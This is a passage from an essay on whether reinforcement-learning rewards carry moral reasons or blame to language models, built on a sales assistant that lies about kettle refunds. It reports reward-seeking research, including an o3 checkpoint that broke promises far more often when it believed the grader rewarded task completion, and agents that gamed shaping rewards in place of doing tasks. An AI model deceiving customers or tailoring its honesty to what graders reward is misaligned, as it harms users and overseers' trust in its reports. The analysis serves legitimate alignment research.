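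The table also simplifies in one important way, because each reply has a logit of its own. In a real model, replies share parameters, so a penalty for one also affects others, including replies to customers who have not yet asked anything. For a small step, the change in the log-probability of some other reply y′ in conversation x′ is approximately

η · A · [∇log π(y′ | x′) · ∇log π(y | x)]

The bracket measures how much the two replies depend on the same parameters in the same way. If a lie about a toaster overlaps heavily with the lie about the kettle, a penalty for one makes both rarer. Evasion might also become rarer if the model produces it in much the same way as the lie. So a correction may spread to other deceit or to other sentences about kettles, and the grader's number doesn't determine which.

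### Does the gradient contain the reason?

Versions A and D both get −1, although the policy document allows refunds in A and rules them out in D. Even if the advantage is −1 in both, the updates differ because ∇log π depends on the document and the wording of the response. The update from A makes a denial less likely when the policy allows refunds. The update from D makes both the denial and the jibe less likely when the denial is true.

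Versions A and B are harder to separate because the replies are identical. But a model with fixed parameters gives the same probabilities whenever it receives the same text, so a deceitful assistant and a careless one must differ somewhere. Perhaps only one has instructions that mention a sales target, or they wrote different reasoning before replying, or their parameters differ. The gradient depends on all of these.

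One could object that the update does contain the reason, since the assistant's reply was wrong because it was deceitful, and the gradient reflects how the assistant came to produce it. This is partly right. If some parameters matter a great deal for misleading people and very little for anything else, a penalty for a misleading reply will probably change them, and the assistant may become more honest in general.

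To test the objection, suppose a grader on the sales team likes the lie in version A and gives it an advantage of +1. Every parameter then moves by the same amount as before, in the opposite direction. Any information about deceit in the gradient is there whether the grader condemns deceit or admires it, so the gradient cannot include the judgment that the reply was wrong because it was deceitful.

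Two graders might also give version A the same score of −1 for different reasons, one because it deceives the customer and the other because it is too curt. Both scores produce the same update. If the assistant knew the graders' reasons, it could satisfy the first by telling the truth, but it could satisfy the second with a longer reply that still deceived the customer.

The gradient therefore carries information about how the model produced the reply. This may include the fact that made the reply wrong, but mixed with many that didn't, such as that the reply was in English, was four words long and was about a kettle. Similarly, a teacher's cross at the bottom of an essay doesn't show where the mistake is, though a student may find it by comparing enough marked essays.

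### Which part of the reply was at fault?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions earned a reward. It is severe for language models because a reply gets a single score but may contain thousands of tokens. Shen and colleagues explain that the usual methods give every token the same advantage, regardless of what it contributed.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, has the model write several replies to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline (some versions also rescale the result). Suppose the assistant in version D writes four replies that all begin "There is no refund on this kettle." Two then mock the customer and get −1, and two apologise and get 0. The average is −0.5, so the rude replies have an advantage of −0.5 and the polite ones +0.5. The shared opening sentence gets two pushes down and two equal pushes up,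 which cancel out. No single score shows which part of a reply was at fault, but comparing the four replies makes the jibes less likely and the apologies more likely.

This depends on the replies differing in the right way. If all four had included a jibe, all four would have scored −1, making the average −1 and every advantage zero. An assistant that was always rude would therefore learn nothing from being penalised every time. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, point out this weakness of GRPO and say that single scores create a "severe credit-assignment bottleneck", which they try to relieve with written feedback. Comparing replies can also reinforce the wrong feature. If both apologetic replies were shorter than the rude ones, the updates would favour brevity as well as courtesy.

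Another remedy is to score each step. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which score only the final answer, from process reward models, which score every step of the reasoning. It also notes that correct and incorrect steps often alternate in long chains of reasoning, yet GRPO penalizes every token of a failed attempt equally.

Process rewards would help with the refund case because they score each step instead of giving the whole reply one score. Suppose the assistant reasons in three written steps: it reads the policy, considers what to do, and drafts a reply. In version B, the −1 falls on the first step, where it misreads the clause about clearance items. In version A, the first step is fine and the −1 falls on the draft. The two versions now produce different updates for roughly the right reasons, one aimed at how the assistant reads and the other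 at how it acts on what it has read.

A −1 on the draft in version A doesn't show whether the assistant's fault was deceiving the customer, departing from the shop's policy or exposing the shop to a complaint. The difference would matter if a customer asked about something the policy didn't cover. Finer scoring would not solve this problem, because even a penalty placed entirely on the word "No" wouldn't show why that word was wrong.

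It is also unclear which step a grader should penalize. On Scanlon's view of blame, the serious fault in version A occurs at the second step, where the assistant gives the sales target more weight than the customer's claim. A grader might reasonably penalize that step, but the update could make the assistant less likely to mention the target in its reasoning without making it less likely to act on it.

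Process rewards also take a lot of work to produce. Shen and colleagues note that developers need either people to label individual steps or many trial runs. In the second approach, the program completes the reply many times from each step and counts how often the result succeeds. This measures how much a step contributes to the final score, so it can't recover information missing from that score.

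Even when credit is assigned to individual tokens, it can go to the wrong ones. Shen and colleagues studied a method in which a model rereads its own answer alongside feedback, such as test results, and each token receives credit according to how much the feedback changes its probability. On a problem about binary strings, stock phrases such as "To solve this problem efficiently" received about as much credit as the choice of algorithm. The researchers reduced this misplaced credit by checking which tokens would also have been likely given unrelated questions. A phrase can thus predict success without contributing to it, and a curt tone might likewise predict dishonesty in the sales assistant's replies.

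### Does the reward become the model's goal?

In standard training, the assistant never reads the −1. The training program uses the score to change the model's parameters, and the next conversation starts with no record of the last. Unlike an employee who sees the mark, the assistant cannot ask itself what the −1 was for unless someone puts the score in its prompt.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued from this in 2022 that a system trained by reinforcement learning need not want reward, though people often say it does. His argument, which applies at least to methods like the one above, is that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those need not have anything to do with reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's tendencies to notice rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later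 finds out about the button, it may not be inclined to press it, since its training has built habits to do with rubbish.

Training can select for systems that get high reward without producing systems that pursue it, because selecting for a result also selects for anything that reliably goes with it. If the robot gets reward exactly when rubbish goes in the bin, training favours a robot that cares about tidiness just as much as it favours one that cares about the button. Turner used evolution to answer the common reply that selecting for high reward should produce systems that pursue it. Evolution selected for the spread of genes, yet people mostly pursue other things, such as friendship and food.

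Turner also argued that reward is a tool for shaping a system and doesn't express how good or bad an outcome is. The best number to use may therefore differ from the trainer's opinion of the act. If he is right, a reward of −1 may be effective at stopping the assistant from lying without expressing any judgment of lying.

Other researchers treat reward as much closer to a goal. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, says the reward function captures an agent's aims and calls it the agent's "North Star". For example, an agent whose reward function ranks cheese above grapes cannot knowingly and competently choose grapes, because choosing competently just means choosing what the function ranks highest. Sripada concludes that such an agent isn't truly morally responsible, since its designer or its biology fixed the function in advance. *When is reward ever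 the optimization target*, a question posted on an online forum, reports that the pseudonymous writer Gwern also argued that reward is in fact the target for a broad range of algorithms.

Much of this disagreement comes from people having different systems in mind. Sripada's agent has learned to predict future reward accurately and acts on those predictions, so its behaviour follows from the reward function. Some systems work roughly like this, predicting the reward for various plans and choosing the best. Turner was writing mainly about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a system's tendencies directly, and about what a limited amount of training produces. The sales assistant is closer to Turner's case, but unlike the rubbish robot, language models have already trained on text about reinforcement learning before their own begins. Turner has since accepted that thoughts about reward could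 therefore be present early in training, and that rewards could strengthen them, but still doubts that ordinary training will produce systems that pursue the reward signal for its own sake.

Recent evidence suggests that something like this can happen. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained two versions of each copy on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other, the preferences were reversed. They gave each version a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A copy from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the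 time after learning that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The late copy's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. This counts against the hope that rewards leave a language model thinking only about the task. It doesn't refute Turner's account of how rewards work, since rewards could have strengthened reasoning about graders. It also doesn't show that the model valued reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader affect its behaviour, whether it wants approval as an end or for some further purpose.

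A penalty for lying could strengthen the sales assistant's tendency to give customers accurate information, or its tendency to work out what graders dislike. Either would make the lie rarer, and the assistant would behave the same way in both cases as long as the grader wants what the developers want. But if the grader liked profitable lies, an assistant that had learned to work out what graders dislike would be more likely to lie than one that had learned to give accurate information.

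### "That was bad" or "do less of that"?

Whatever the model ends up wanting, the penalty itself could be an evaluation ("that was bad") or an instruction ("do less of that"). An evaluation is at least a judgment of the conduct, but an instruction might not be, since a trainer can tell a dog to stop barking without thinking the barking was wrong.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan argues in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) that some signals both describe and direct. When a parent says, "No Johnny, we don't eat peas with our fingers," the sentence describes how the family eats and directs Johnny to eat that way. Similarly, when the chair says "The meeting is adjourned", the words report that the meeting has ended and cause people to leave. Millikan named these signals after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. She suggests that human intentions may work in the same way,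 since they guide what people do and also let them plan around what they will do.

A penalty might be one of these signals, which both describe and direct, since it comes from a judgment about a reply and changes how likely that reply is. But the category may be too broad. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga considers theories on which a signal's content depends on its biological function, and argues that if simple signals both describe and direct in Millikan's sense, these theories imply that all representations do. Learning that a penalty does too would then tell us little.

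The brain offers a closer comparison with training. Many animals seem to learn from the difference between the reward they expected and what they got, which researchers call a reward prediction error. de Font Reaulx gives the standard formula in slides for a talk on reinforcement learning:

δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s)

Here r is the reward, V(s) is the value the animal predicted in the first situation, and V(s′) is the value it predicts in the next. In the talk's example, a mouse hears a sound and then receives cheese worth 1. If the mouse attached no value to the sound beforehand and expects no further reward, the error δ is 1, and its brain raises the value it attaches to the sound. Once the sound reliably predicts cheese, the cheese produces no error, but if the cheese doesn't come after the sound, the error is −1.

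According to Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that these error signals represent something about the animal's own representations. An error of −1 means that there is no cheese and also that the value the animal had attached to the sound was too high. A simple animal could have such signals, because they need not involve any concept of a mind.

The advantage resembles a prediction error because both compare a reward with a baseline. The resemblance is closest in proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. When a reply does worse than the critic predicted, the error concerns the critic's stored estimate, which the program then corrects. GRPO has no critic, and its baseline is the average score of a few replies, which nothing in the model predicted. Shea's argument could therefore support the idea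 that a penalty in PPO represents a mistaken estimate of value, but it is harder to apply to GRPO. Even in PPO, the mistaken estimate belongs to the critic rather than to the network that writes the replies.

### Commands and evaluations in pain

Philosophers have had a similar argument about pain and pleasure. On the imperative view, an unpleasant experience is a kind of command, while on the evaluative view it represents something as bad. Colin Klein has defended an imperative theory of pain, although Carruthers notes that it covers only pain's sensory side, not its unpleasantness. Manolo Martínez extends the idea to unpleasantness, so that a backache amounts to "Get less of this bodily damage in the back!" Barlassina (2020), in *Beyond good and bad*, prefers a version in which the command is to get less of the experience itself.

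Martínez and Klein (2016) used a test for telling descriptions from commands, which Martínez and Barlassina have since applied to pleasant and unpleasant experiences in general in *The informational profile of valence* (2026). The test compares how much a signal reduces uncertainty about its source with how much it reduces uncertainty about what its user will do. Seeing a tree reveals a lot about the world but little about what the person will do next, so it is a description. An instruction from the brain to move a hand reveals a lot about the coming movement but little about the world, so it is a command. A signal that is equally informative about both is one of Millikan's double signals. Their second test considers where the signal occurs, since descriptions tend to come soon after the senses take in information, while commands come just before behaviour.

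Martínez and Barlassina think unpleasantness counts as a command on both tests. In a 1976 experiment by Mower, people rated how pleasant various temperatures felt when their bodies were at different temperatures. Warmth felt pleasant to people who were cold and unpleasant to people who were hot, so the ratings were a poor guide to the temperature outside or inside the body. Other studies show that such feelings are good predictors of what people do next.

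Carruthers answers that the feeling instead tracks how good or bad the situation is for the organism. Warmth is good for a cold body and bad for a hot one, as the ratings show. Martínez and Barlassina object that "cold body in warm surroundings, or hot body in cool surroundings" is an oddly disjointed thing for a feeling to represent, whereas "less of this!" is simple. This objection seems weak, because many useful properties look disjointed when someone lists their instances, and being good for an animal is no more arbitrary a category than being food.

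Carruthers also argues that learning can be explained without commands. Someone bites into an apple expecting a certain amount of pleasure, gets less, and lowers the value they attach to apples. Every stage involves values, so commands seem unnecessary. Also, if the horror of seeing a gruesome accident were a command to have less of that experience, people should automatically look away, but many stare. Carruthers thinks defenders of commands must at least accept that unpleasantness is both a command and a source of information, since it reliably indicates what is good and bad for the organism.

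Martínez and Barlassina reply that when scientists write about "value" in learning and decision-making, they usually mean a technical quantity that summarises what an animal will choose, and that this doesn't require the animal to represent anything as good. The same caution applies to machine learning, where "value" means expected future reward.

### Applying the theories to a training reward

Tests from the debate about pain are general enough to try on training rewards, although nobody in that debate was trying to interpret such rewards. Suppose half of the sales assistant's replies are bad, and a grader gives bad replies −1 and good ones +1 but gets one in ten wrong. With a baseline of zero, the score carries one bit of information about whether training will push the model toward or away from the reply, but only about 0.53 bits about whether the reply was bad. Under Martínez and Barlassina's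 first test, the −1 is therefore a command. If the grader never made a mistake, both figures would be one bit, and the −1 would be a double signal that also describes the reply.

It seems odd that a grader's carelessness could turn descriptions into commands, since a thermometer that is sometimes wrong still describes the temperature. Martínez and Barlassina say that their tests provide only defeasible evidence, and the first test looks unreliable here. But the second test also favours reading the score as a command, because the score arrives after the grader has judged the reply and just before the program changes the parameters.

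Carruthers's approach suggests that the penalty is an evaluation. On this approach, what a signal represents depends on the information that explains why a system came to use the signal as it does. Developers use scores in training because the scores track how good replies are, and they would replace a grader whose scores did not. On this view, −1 represents the reply as bad, even when the grader has made a mistake.

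But the program adjusts the assistant using a reply's advantage, which is its score minus the average score. Suppose the assistant's replies to an angry customer are so rude that they average −3, and one milder insult gets −1. Its advantage is +2, so the program makes the milder insult more likely, even though the grader penalized it. A positive advantage means something like "better than usual", which can be true of an insult the grader disapproves of.

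Someone could also accept that a reward is an evaluation when it leaves the grader and still deny that the assistant receives one. The grader sends the score and the training program uses it, so a meaningful signal may well pass between them. The assistant is more like a plant whose gardener reads "too tall" on a note and prunes it. The plant ends up shorter because of the note but never receives it. This fits Turner's picture of reward as a shaping tool.

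A penalty gives the direction of the correction if it is a command, and adds only a comparative verdict if it is an evaluation. A command resembles blame less than it might seem to. Blame as Wallace understands it involves holding someone to a demand, and the demand in version A, "Do not deceive customers", already applies to lies that the assistant has not yet told. The command in a penalty is "less of this", where "this" is one reply in one conversation, and how far it extends to other replies depends on the model's parameters. Johnny's parent mentioned the peas, the fingers and what "we" do, so Johnny could work out that the rule probably covers carrots as well. If the parent had only frowned, he might have concluded that he should stop eating peas.

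## Does the size of a penalty show how wrong the act was?

A penalty might show how wrong a reply was even if it can't show why. The lie is scored −3, the jibe −2 and the careless misreading −1 for this reason. Courts have long used prison terms in a similar way, with longer terms for more serious crimes.

### Severity as a measure of blame

Andrew von Hirsch, a theorist of criminal sentencing, defends treating a penalty's severity as a sign of how wrong the act was. In *Proportionality, Censure, and the Principles of Sentencing*, he argues that to punish people is to do something unpleasant to them in a way that conveys disapproval of what they did. A fine and a tax may cost the same, but only the fine implies that the payer did wrong. If punishment expresses blame, a court that punishes one crime more severely than another condemns it more strongly.

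Suppose offenders A and B commit equally serious crimes, but the court thinks B is more likely to reoffend and gives B a longer sentence. The longer sentence may well prevent some crimes, but von Hirsch objects that it treats B as more to blame than A, when B is not.

The gravity of armed robbery doesn't determine whether a robber deserves two years or three. Von Hirsch therefore separates the order of penalties from their overall level. The order should follow ordinal proportionality, which *Retributivism and Proportionality* defines as punishing more serious crimes more severely and equally serious crimes equally. The overall level is partly a convention. If a country halved all its sentences, that would not show that its judges considered robbery less wrong than before. The idea has influenced sentencing in practice. England made proportionality its main criterion for sentences in 1991,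 according to von Hirsch's *Censure and Sanctions* (1995).

A penalty's severity shows the degree of blame only to someone who knows the scale. Three years for robbery marks it as worse than burglary if burglars get one year, but as less serious if they get five. Courts must also be able to rank crimes of different kinds. Von Hirsch grades seriousness by the harm done and the offender's culpability, and compares different harms by how much they typically reduce a person's quality of life. Seriousness in this sense could come in degrees even if, as some philosophers argue, wrongness does not. Penalties need a common measure too, and Husak points out in *The Metric of Punishment Severity* that we have to decide whether this measure is wholly objective or depends partly on how the punished person responds.

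Because seriousness combines harm with culpability, a cheap but spiteful wrong and a costly but careless one might both get −2.

Von Hirsch also thinks that a penalty stops conveying censure if it is too severe. Censure appeals to people who can consider whether they did wrong, and who might feel remorse or argue back. As penalties rise, the threat increasingly outweighs the moral appeal, until punishment resembles what Hegel called raising a stick to a dog.

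### Multiplying every reward

Suppose a grader changes its penalties from −3, −2 and −1 to −30, −20 and −10, and multiplies every other reward by ten as well. The expected reward J of every policy is then ten times what it was, so the ranking of policies doesn't change and the best policy stays the best. The same holds for any positive multiplier. This fits von Hirsch's view that the overall level of penalties is a convention, and the rescaling preserves everything that ordinal proportionality requires.

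Training may still reach that policy by a different route, because the basic update now moves the parameters ten times as far. But developers can compensate by reducing the step size, and popular optimisers such as Adam do much of this automatically by dividing each step by a running measure of the size of recent gradients.

The overall level matters more when developers try to keep the model close to its original behaviour. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual objective as the expected reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference model. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(R/β), where R is the reply's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

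Suppose an assistant originally lies half the time, β is 1, and the reward penalizes only lying. With a penalty of −1, the best policy lies 27% of the time, and with −3 it lies 5% of the time. The larger penalty therefore makes a lasting difference, but the result also depends on how often the assistant lied originally. An assistant that originally lied 99% of the time would still lie 83% of the time under a penalty of −3. Liu and colleagues leave this restraint out of their own experiments, which developers of reasoning models can often do when fixed rules check the answers.

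### Dividing by the spread

GRPO, which compares several replies to the same question, removes much more of the information about size. In its standard form, the advantage of reply i is

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The standard deviation measures how far the rewards typically lie from their mean. Suppose the assistant writes four replies, and the grader gives −1 to a lie and 0 to the other three. The mean is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the lie has an advantage of −0.75/0.43 = −1.73. If the grader considers the lie a hundred times worse and gives it −100, the mean is −25, the standard deviation is 43.3, and the advantage is −1.73 again. (Some programs calculate the standard deviation slightly differently and get −1.5 in both cases.)

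| Rewards for four replies | Advantages |
|---|---|
| −1, 0, 0, 0 | −1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 |
| −100, 0, 0, 0 | −1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 |
| −100, −100, −100, −100 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| −3, −2, −1, 0 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| −30, −2, −1, 0 | −1.73, 0.50, 0.58, 0.66 |
| −3, −3, −3, −3.01 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |

Advantages partly preserve the relative sizes of penalties within a group. If the four replies are a lie, a jibe, a careless misreading and a faultless answer, scored −3, −2, −1 and 0, their advantages keep the same order and even spacing. But if the grader then lowers the lie's score to −30, the jibe's advantage rises from −0.45 to +0.50. Training now makes the jibe more likely, although its score is still −2.

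In the last row, all four replies are lies, and the grader takes another 0.01 off one of them for wordiness. The wordy lie gets the same advantage as the −100 lie in the second row, and the other three lies become more likely. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two replies in a group, the advantages after the division show only which reply did better.

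Comparisons between conversations are less reliable. A lie that scores −3 in one conversation and a misreading that scores −1 in another both get −1.73 if the other three replies in each group are faultless. Ordinal proportionality mainly concerns such comparisons, since courts sentence robbers and burglars in separate trials.

An assistant that rarely lies also gets a stronger correction for each lie than one that lies half the time. If one reply in eight is a lie and scores −1, its advantage is −2.65, but if four in eight are lies, each has an advantage of −1. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as a bias towards questions on which the model's replies are nearly all good or nearly all bad. A judge who sentenced this way would punish first offenders more harshly than repeat offenders, but von Hirsch favours a modest discount for first offenders.

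The penalty per token also depends on the length of the reply. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens in each reply, so each token in a 200-token lie gets a fiftieth of the penalty that each token in a four-token lie gets. Liu and colleagues think this may partly explain why models' wrong answers grow longer during training.

Reward clipping discards information about size more crudely. Clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1 turns −3, −2 and −1 all into −1. DeepMind's 2015 Atari-playing program did this, partly so that the same settings would work for games with very different scores.

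### Variants that keep the size

Liu and colleagues proposed a version of GRPO called Dr. GRPO, which drops both the division by the standard deviation and the adjustment for length. In a group of four with one bad reply, a score of −1 then gives an advantage of −0.75, and −100 gives −75. A similar method, RLOO, compares each reply with the average of the other replies. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that its advantages equal those of Dr. GRPO multiplied by a constant, which is 4/3 for groups of four. With either method, a lie scored −3 in one conversation gets three times the correction of a misreading scored −1 in another, if the other replies in both groups are faultless. If all four replies in a group are equally bad, there is still no correction.

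Researchers disagree about whether to keep the division, for reasons unrelated to ethics. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dropping it improved the quality and variety of replies when the rewards came from a reward model. Such rewards are noisy, and dividing by a small spread magnifies the noise. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that the division makes models overconfident when they predict uncertain outcomes. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), however, argues that the division usefully adapts the step size to each question.

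Dropping the division can also go badly wrong. *GDPO* (2026) describes a small Qwen model trained to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. With the division, the model got the format right 76% of the time. Without it, the model never got the format right, though its average accuracy hardly changed (from 30.2% to 29.3%). The paper's own method, which normalises each reward separately before combining them, reached 81% on format. If developers applied this method to honesty and courtesy, they would have to add weights afterwards to make a serious lie count for more than a slight discourtesy.

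Whether a penalty of −3 counts three times as much as one of −1 depends on a choice that engineers make mainly to keep training stable.

### Penalties that cancel out

Some penalties have nothing to do with wrongdoing. Developers often add extra rewards along the way to guide learning, which is known as reward shaping. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of shaping never changes which policy is best. The developer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might represent how promising the state is. A move from s to the next state s′ then earns an extra reward of

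F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the learner multiplies future rewards for every step of delay.

To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards along a path from s₀ to s_T, discounting each one:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore changes the expected reward of every policy by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. With bonuses that lack this form, an agent can sometimes get more reward by going round in circles.

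Suppose the developers of the sales assistant want it to look up the refund policy before replying. They set γ to 1, and give a potential of 5 to states where the policy is open and 0 to the start and end of the conversation. An honest reply earns +1 and a lie earns −1.

| | Opening the policy | Replying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the policy, then tells the truth | +5 | 1 − 5 = −4 | +1 |
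| Lies without opening the policy | (skips this step) | −1 | −1 |

The honest reply has the lowest reward in the table, even though nothing was wrong with it. The −5 only cancels the +5 from the step before. A learner that already predicts its rewards accurately would not treat the −4 as worse than predicted, because its prediction would already include losing the 5 whatever it replied. But someone who saw only the rewards for the two replies and used their size to measure wrongness would conclude that telling the truth was four times as bad as lying.

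This kind of shaping can also arise without anyone choosing potentials by hand. Shen and colleagues note that the token-level credit they studied takes this form when the feedback is pass or fail. A negative value for a token then means the chance of passing has fallen.

Normalisation can make shaping rewards unsafe even when they are small. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents on simulated household tasks. Agents earned 10 points for success, plus shaping rewards for predicting what they would observe next, which were capped at a total of 0.1 per attempt. But when every attempt in a group failed, the shaping rewards were almost the only difference between the attempts' scores, and dividing by the standard deviation scaled them up to the size of an ordinary reward signal.

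Wang tried multiplying the predictions' score by 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were about the same in all three runs, between 7 and 9 in either direction. By the end of each run, the agents completed at most 1% of the tasks because they had learned to make their surroundings predictable instead. Removing only the division brought performance back to the level of agents without the extra rewards. The 1999 theorem did not strictly cover this case, since it assumes potentials that do not depend on the policy, and Wang's depended on the agents' own predictions.

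### Moral scores in text games

A penalty for wrongdoing should not cancel out, because its purpose is to change which action is best. An early example is Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 annotated text adventure games that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2021. According to Timmerman (2023) in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, each label recorded whether an action was good or bad, whether it concerned the player or others, and how serious it was, from 1 to 3.

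The agent itself received only a single morality score for each possible action, from a language model trained on everyday moral judgments. The program added this score to its estimate of how far the action would advance the game, so the agent could pass over an immoral action for one that would advance the game less. Compared with an agent that ignored morality, this one did 37% less wrong relative to its progress, though both completed only about 3.5% of the games.

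Researchers used the detailed labels when they evaluated the agent, but there too they reduced them to one number, the sum of the degrees of all the bad actions in a game. That total doesn't show whom an action harmed, and three faults of degree 1 count the same as one fault of degree 3. Adding degrees assumes more than ordinal proportionality does, because an annotator who rates one act a 3 and another a 1 has ranked them but may not think the first is exactly three times as bad.

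Timmerman tried to keep more of the moral content. Five annotators relabelled *Suspect*, a murder mystery, with separate scores from −3 to 3 for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. "Try to break the lock" got −2 for fairness and −2 for authority. But the agent still needed a single number to choose between actions, so the program divided the scores by three, weighted them and added them. With equal weights, breaking the lock comes to −0.27. An act that scored −2 for care and −2 for loyalty, such as hurting a friend, would get the same total. The annotators disagreed about many actions at first and had to settle the scores by discussion, which suggests that they did not start with a shared scale.

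### The price of a lie

The reward for an act can outweigh a finite penalty for it. Suppose keeping a sale earns the assistant +2, and a lie earns it −3 if the grader notices. If the grader notices half of all lies, a lie that saves a sale earns 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 on average. If telling the truth earns 0, training will make such lies more common, even though the grader penalizes every lie it notices.

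More generally, let b be the gain from lying, f the size of the penalty and q the chance of detection. Lying increases the average reward whenever b is greater than q × f, so the break-even penalty is b/q, which is 4 in this example. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would not discourage lying, because the gain would grow by the same factor as the penalty.

Developers who want to prevent lies therefore have a reason to set penalties according to how much a lie gains and how often it is caught. A trivial fib that earns +2 and is caught 1% of the time needs a penalty above 200. A serious fraud that earns the same but is always caught needs a penalty only slightly above 2. Reading these penalties as degrees of blame would make the fib seem a hundred times worse than the fraud. Von Hirsch made the same objection to offender B's longer sentence, which reflected a prediction rather than the gravity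 of the crime.

The size of a penalty might reasonably represent how much a moral reason weighs, but it doesn't show what kinds of consideration can outweigh that reason. Most people think saving a life can outweigh the reason against lying, but no commission seems large enough to justify cheating a customer. The program treats any reward of more than 3 as outweighing a penalty of −3, whatever the reward was for.

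### Fines at day-care centres

People sometimes treat penalties as prices too. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and when they were late a teacher had to wait. After four weeks, six centres that the researchers had picked at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected ten or more minutes late. The fine ended after week 16. The other four centres never had one. These are the average numbers of late pickups per centre each week:

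| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and did not fall when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have worried that a centre would do something drastic, such as excluding their child, until the fine showed them that a small payment was the worst that would happen. Or the fine may have changed how parents saw the teachers' extra time, from a kindness they should not abuse to a service they could buy. The second explanation needs an additional assumption, "Once a commodity, always a commodity," to account for lateness staying high after the fine ended.

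Parents may also have judged how serious lateness was by the size of the fine. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The fine for illegal parking was 75 shekels, and the fine for not cleaning up after a dog was 360. A parent who read fines the way von Hirsch reads sentences would have concluded that making a teacher wait was a very minor wrong. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

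*Revenge of the Game Theorist* quotes the economist Ariel Rubinstein, who looked into how the study's data were collected and complained that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment with changes Rubinstein had suggested and with records for each family. Lateness rose again in the six centres with a fine, and rose further after the fine ended. The increase was greatest among families who had often been late before. In online surveys about an imaginary day-care centre, however, people say that a fine would make them late less often, and that they would go back to their old habits once it ended. These surveys can't show what parents would actually do, but they make it less certain that the Haifa result holds generally.

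By contrast, Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that late pickups fell by about 40% after the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began to fine late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013, from an estimated 159 a month in 2012 to 96. Parents had helped to design the scheme, persistent offenders could lose their places, and a letter explained that lateness disrupted the staff's family lives. Deschamps and Pénin say that they cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the consultation and the explanation. The 2012 estimate also relies on records from only 11 centres, and there was no control group.

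In Asnières, the fine rose with every quarter of an hour, so for any one family a larger fine usually meant a longer delay. Fines couldn't be compared this way between families, because the same quarter of an hour cost a poor family €1 and a rich one €10. A parent could work out the delay from the bill only because the town had published its charges. A grader could likewise publish a scale of penalties based on seriousness, and a person with that scale and the original scores could tell how wrong each act was. The assistant doesn't get such a scale from the update itself, and in standard GRPO, dividing by the spread of the scores has already removed most of the differences in penalty size between conversations.

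## Can a whole reward function encode reasons?

The reason for a single penalty can't be determined from its sign and size. But an assistant in training receives thousands of rewards, all from the same reward function, and someone who saw enough of them might work out what that function penalizes.

### Learning from contrasting cases

Suppose a grader scores four replies to customers as follows.

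| | Polite | Rude |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | −1 |
| False | −2 | −3 |

Any one of these scores could have many explanations. Together, they show that a falsehood costs 2 whether or not the reply is polite, and that rudeness costs 1 whether or not the reply is true. They fit the formula

R = −2 × (reply is false) − 1 × (reply is rude)

where each bracket equals 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. A learner that found this formula could tell lying from rudeness, and would know which the grader considers worse. More features need more cases, but not impossibly many. If ten features each carry a fixed penalty and the penalties simply add up, eleven well-chosen replies are enough to work out all of them.

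This is better than a private code in which −2 happens to stand for falsehood, because the falsehood made the difference. The grader would not have penalized the reply if it had been true and otherwise the same. A learner that discovers this has a fair answer to "Why should I not have told the customer that?" Children probably learn many rules of conduct similarly, from people's reactions to cases that differ in one respect.

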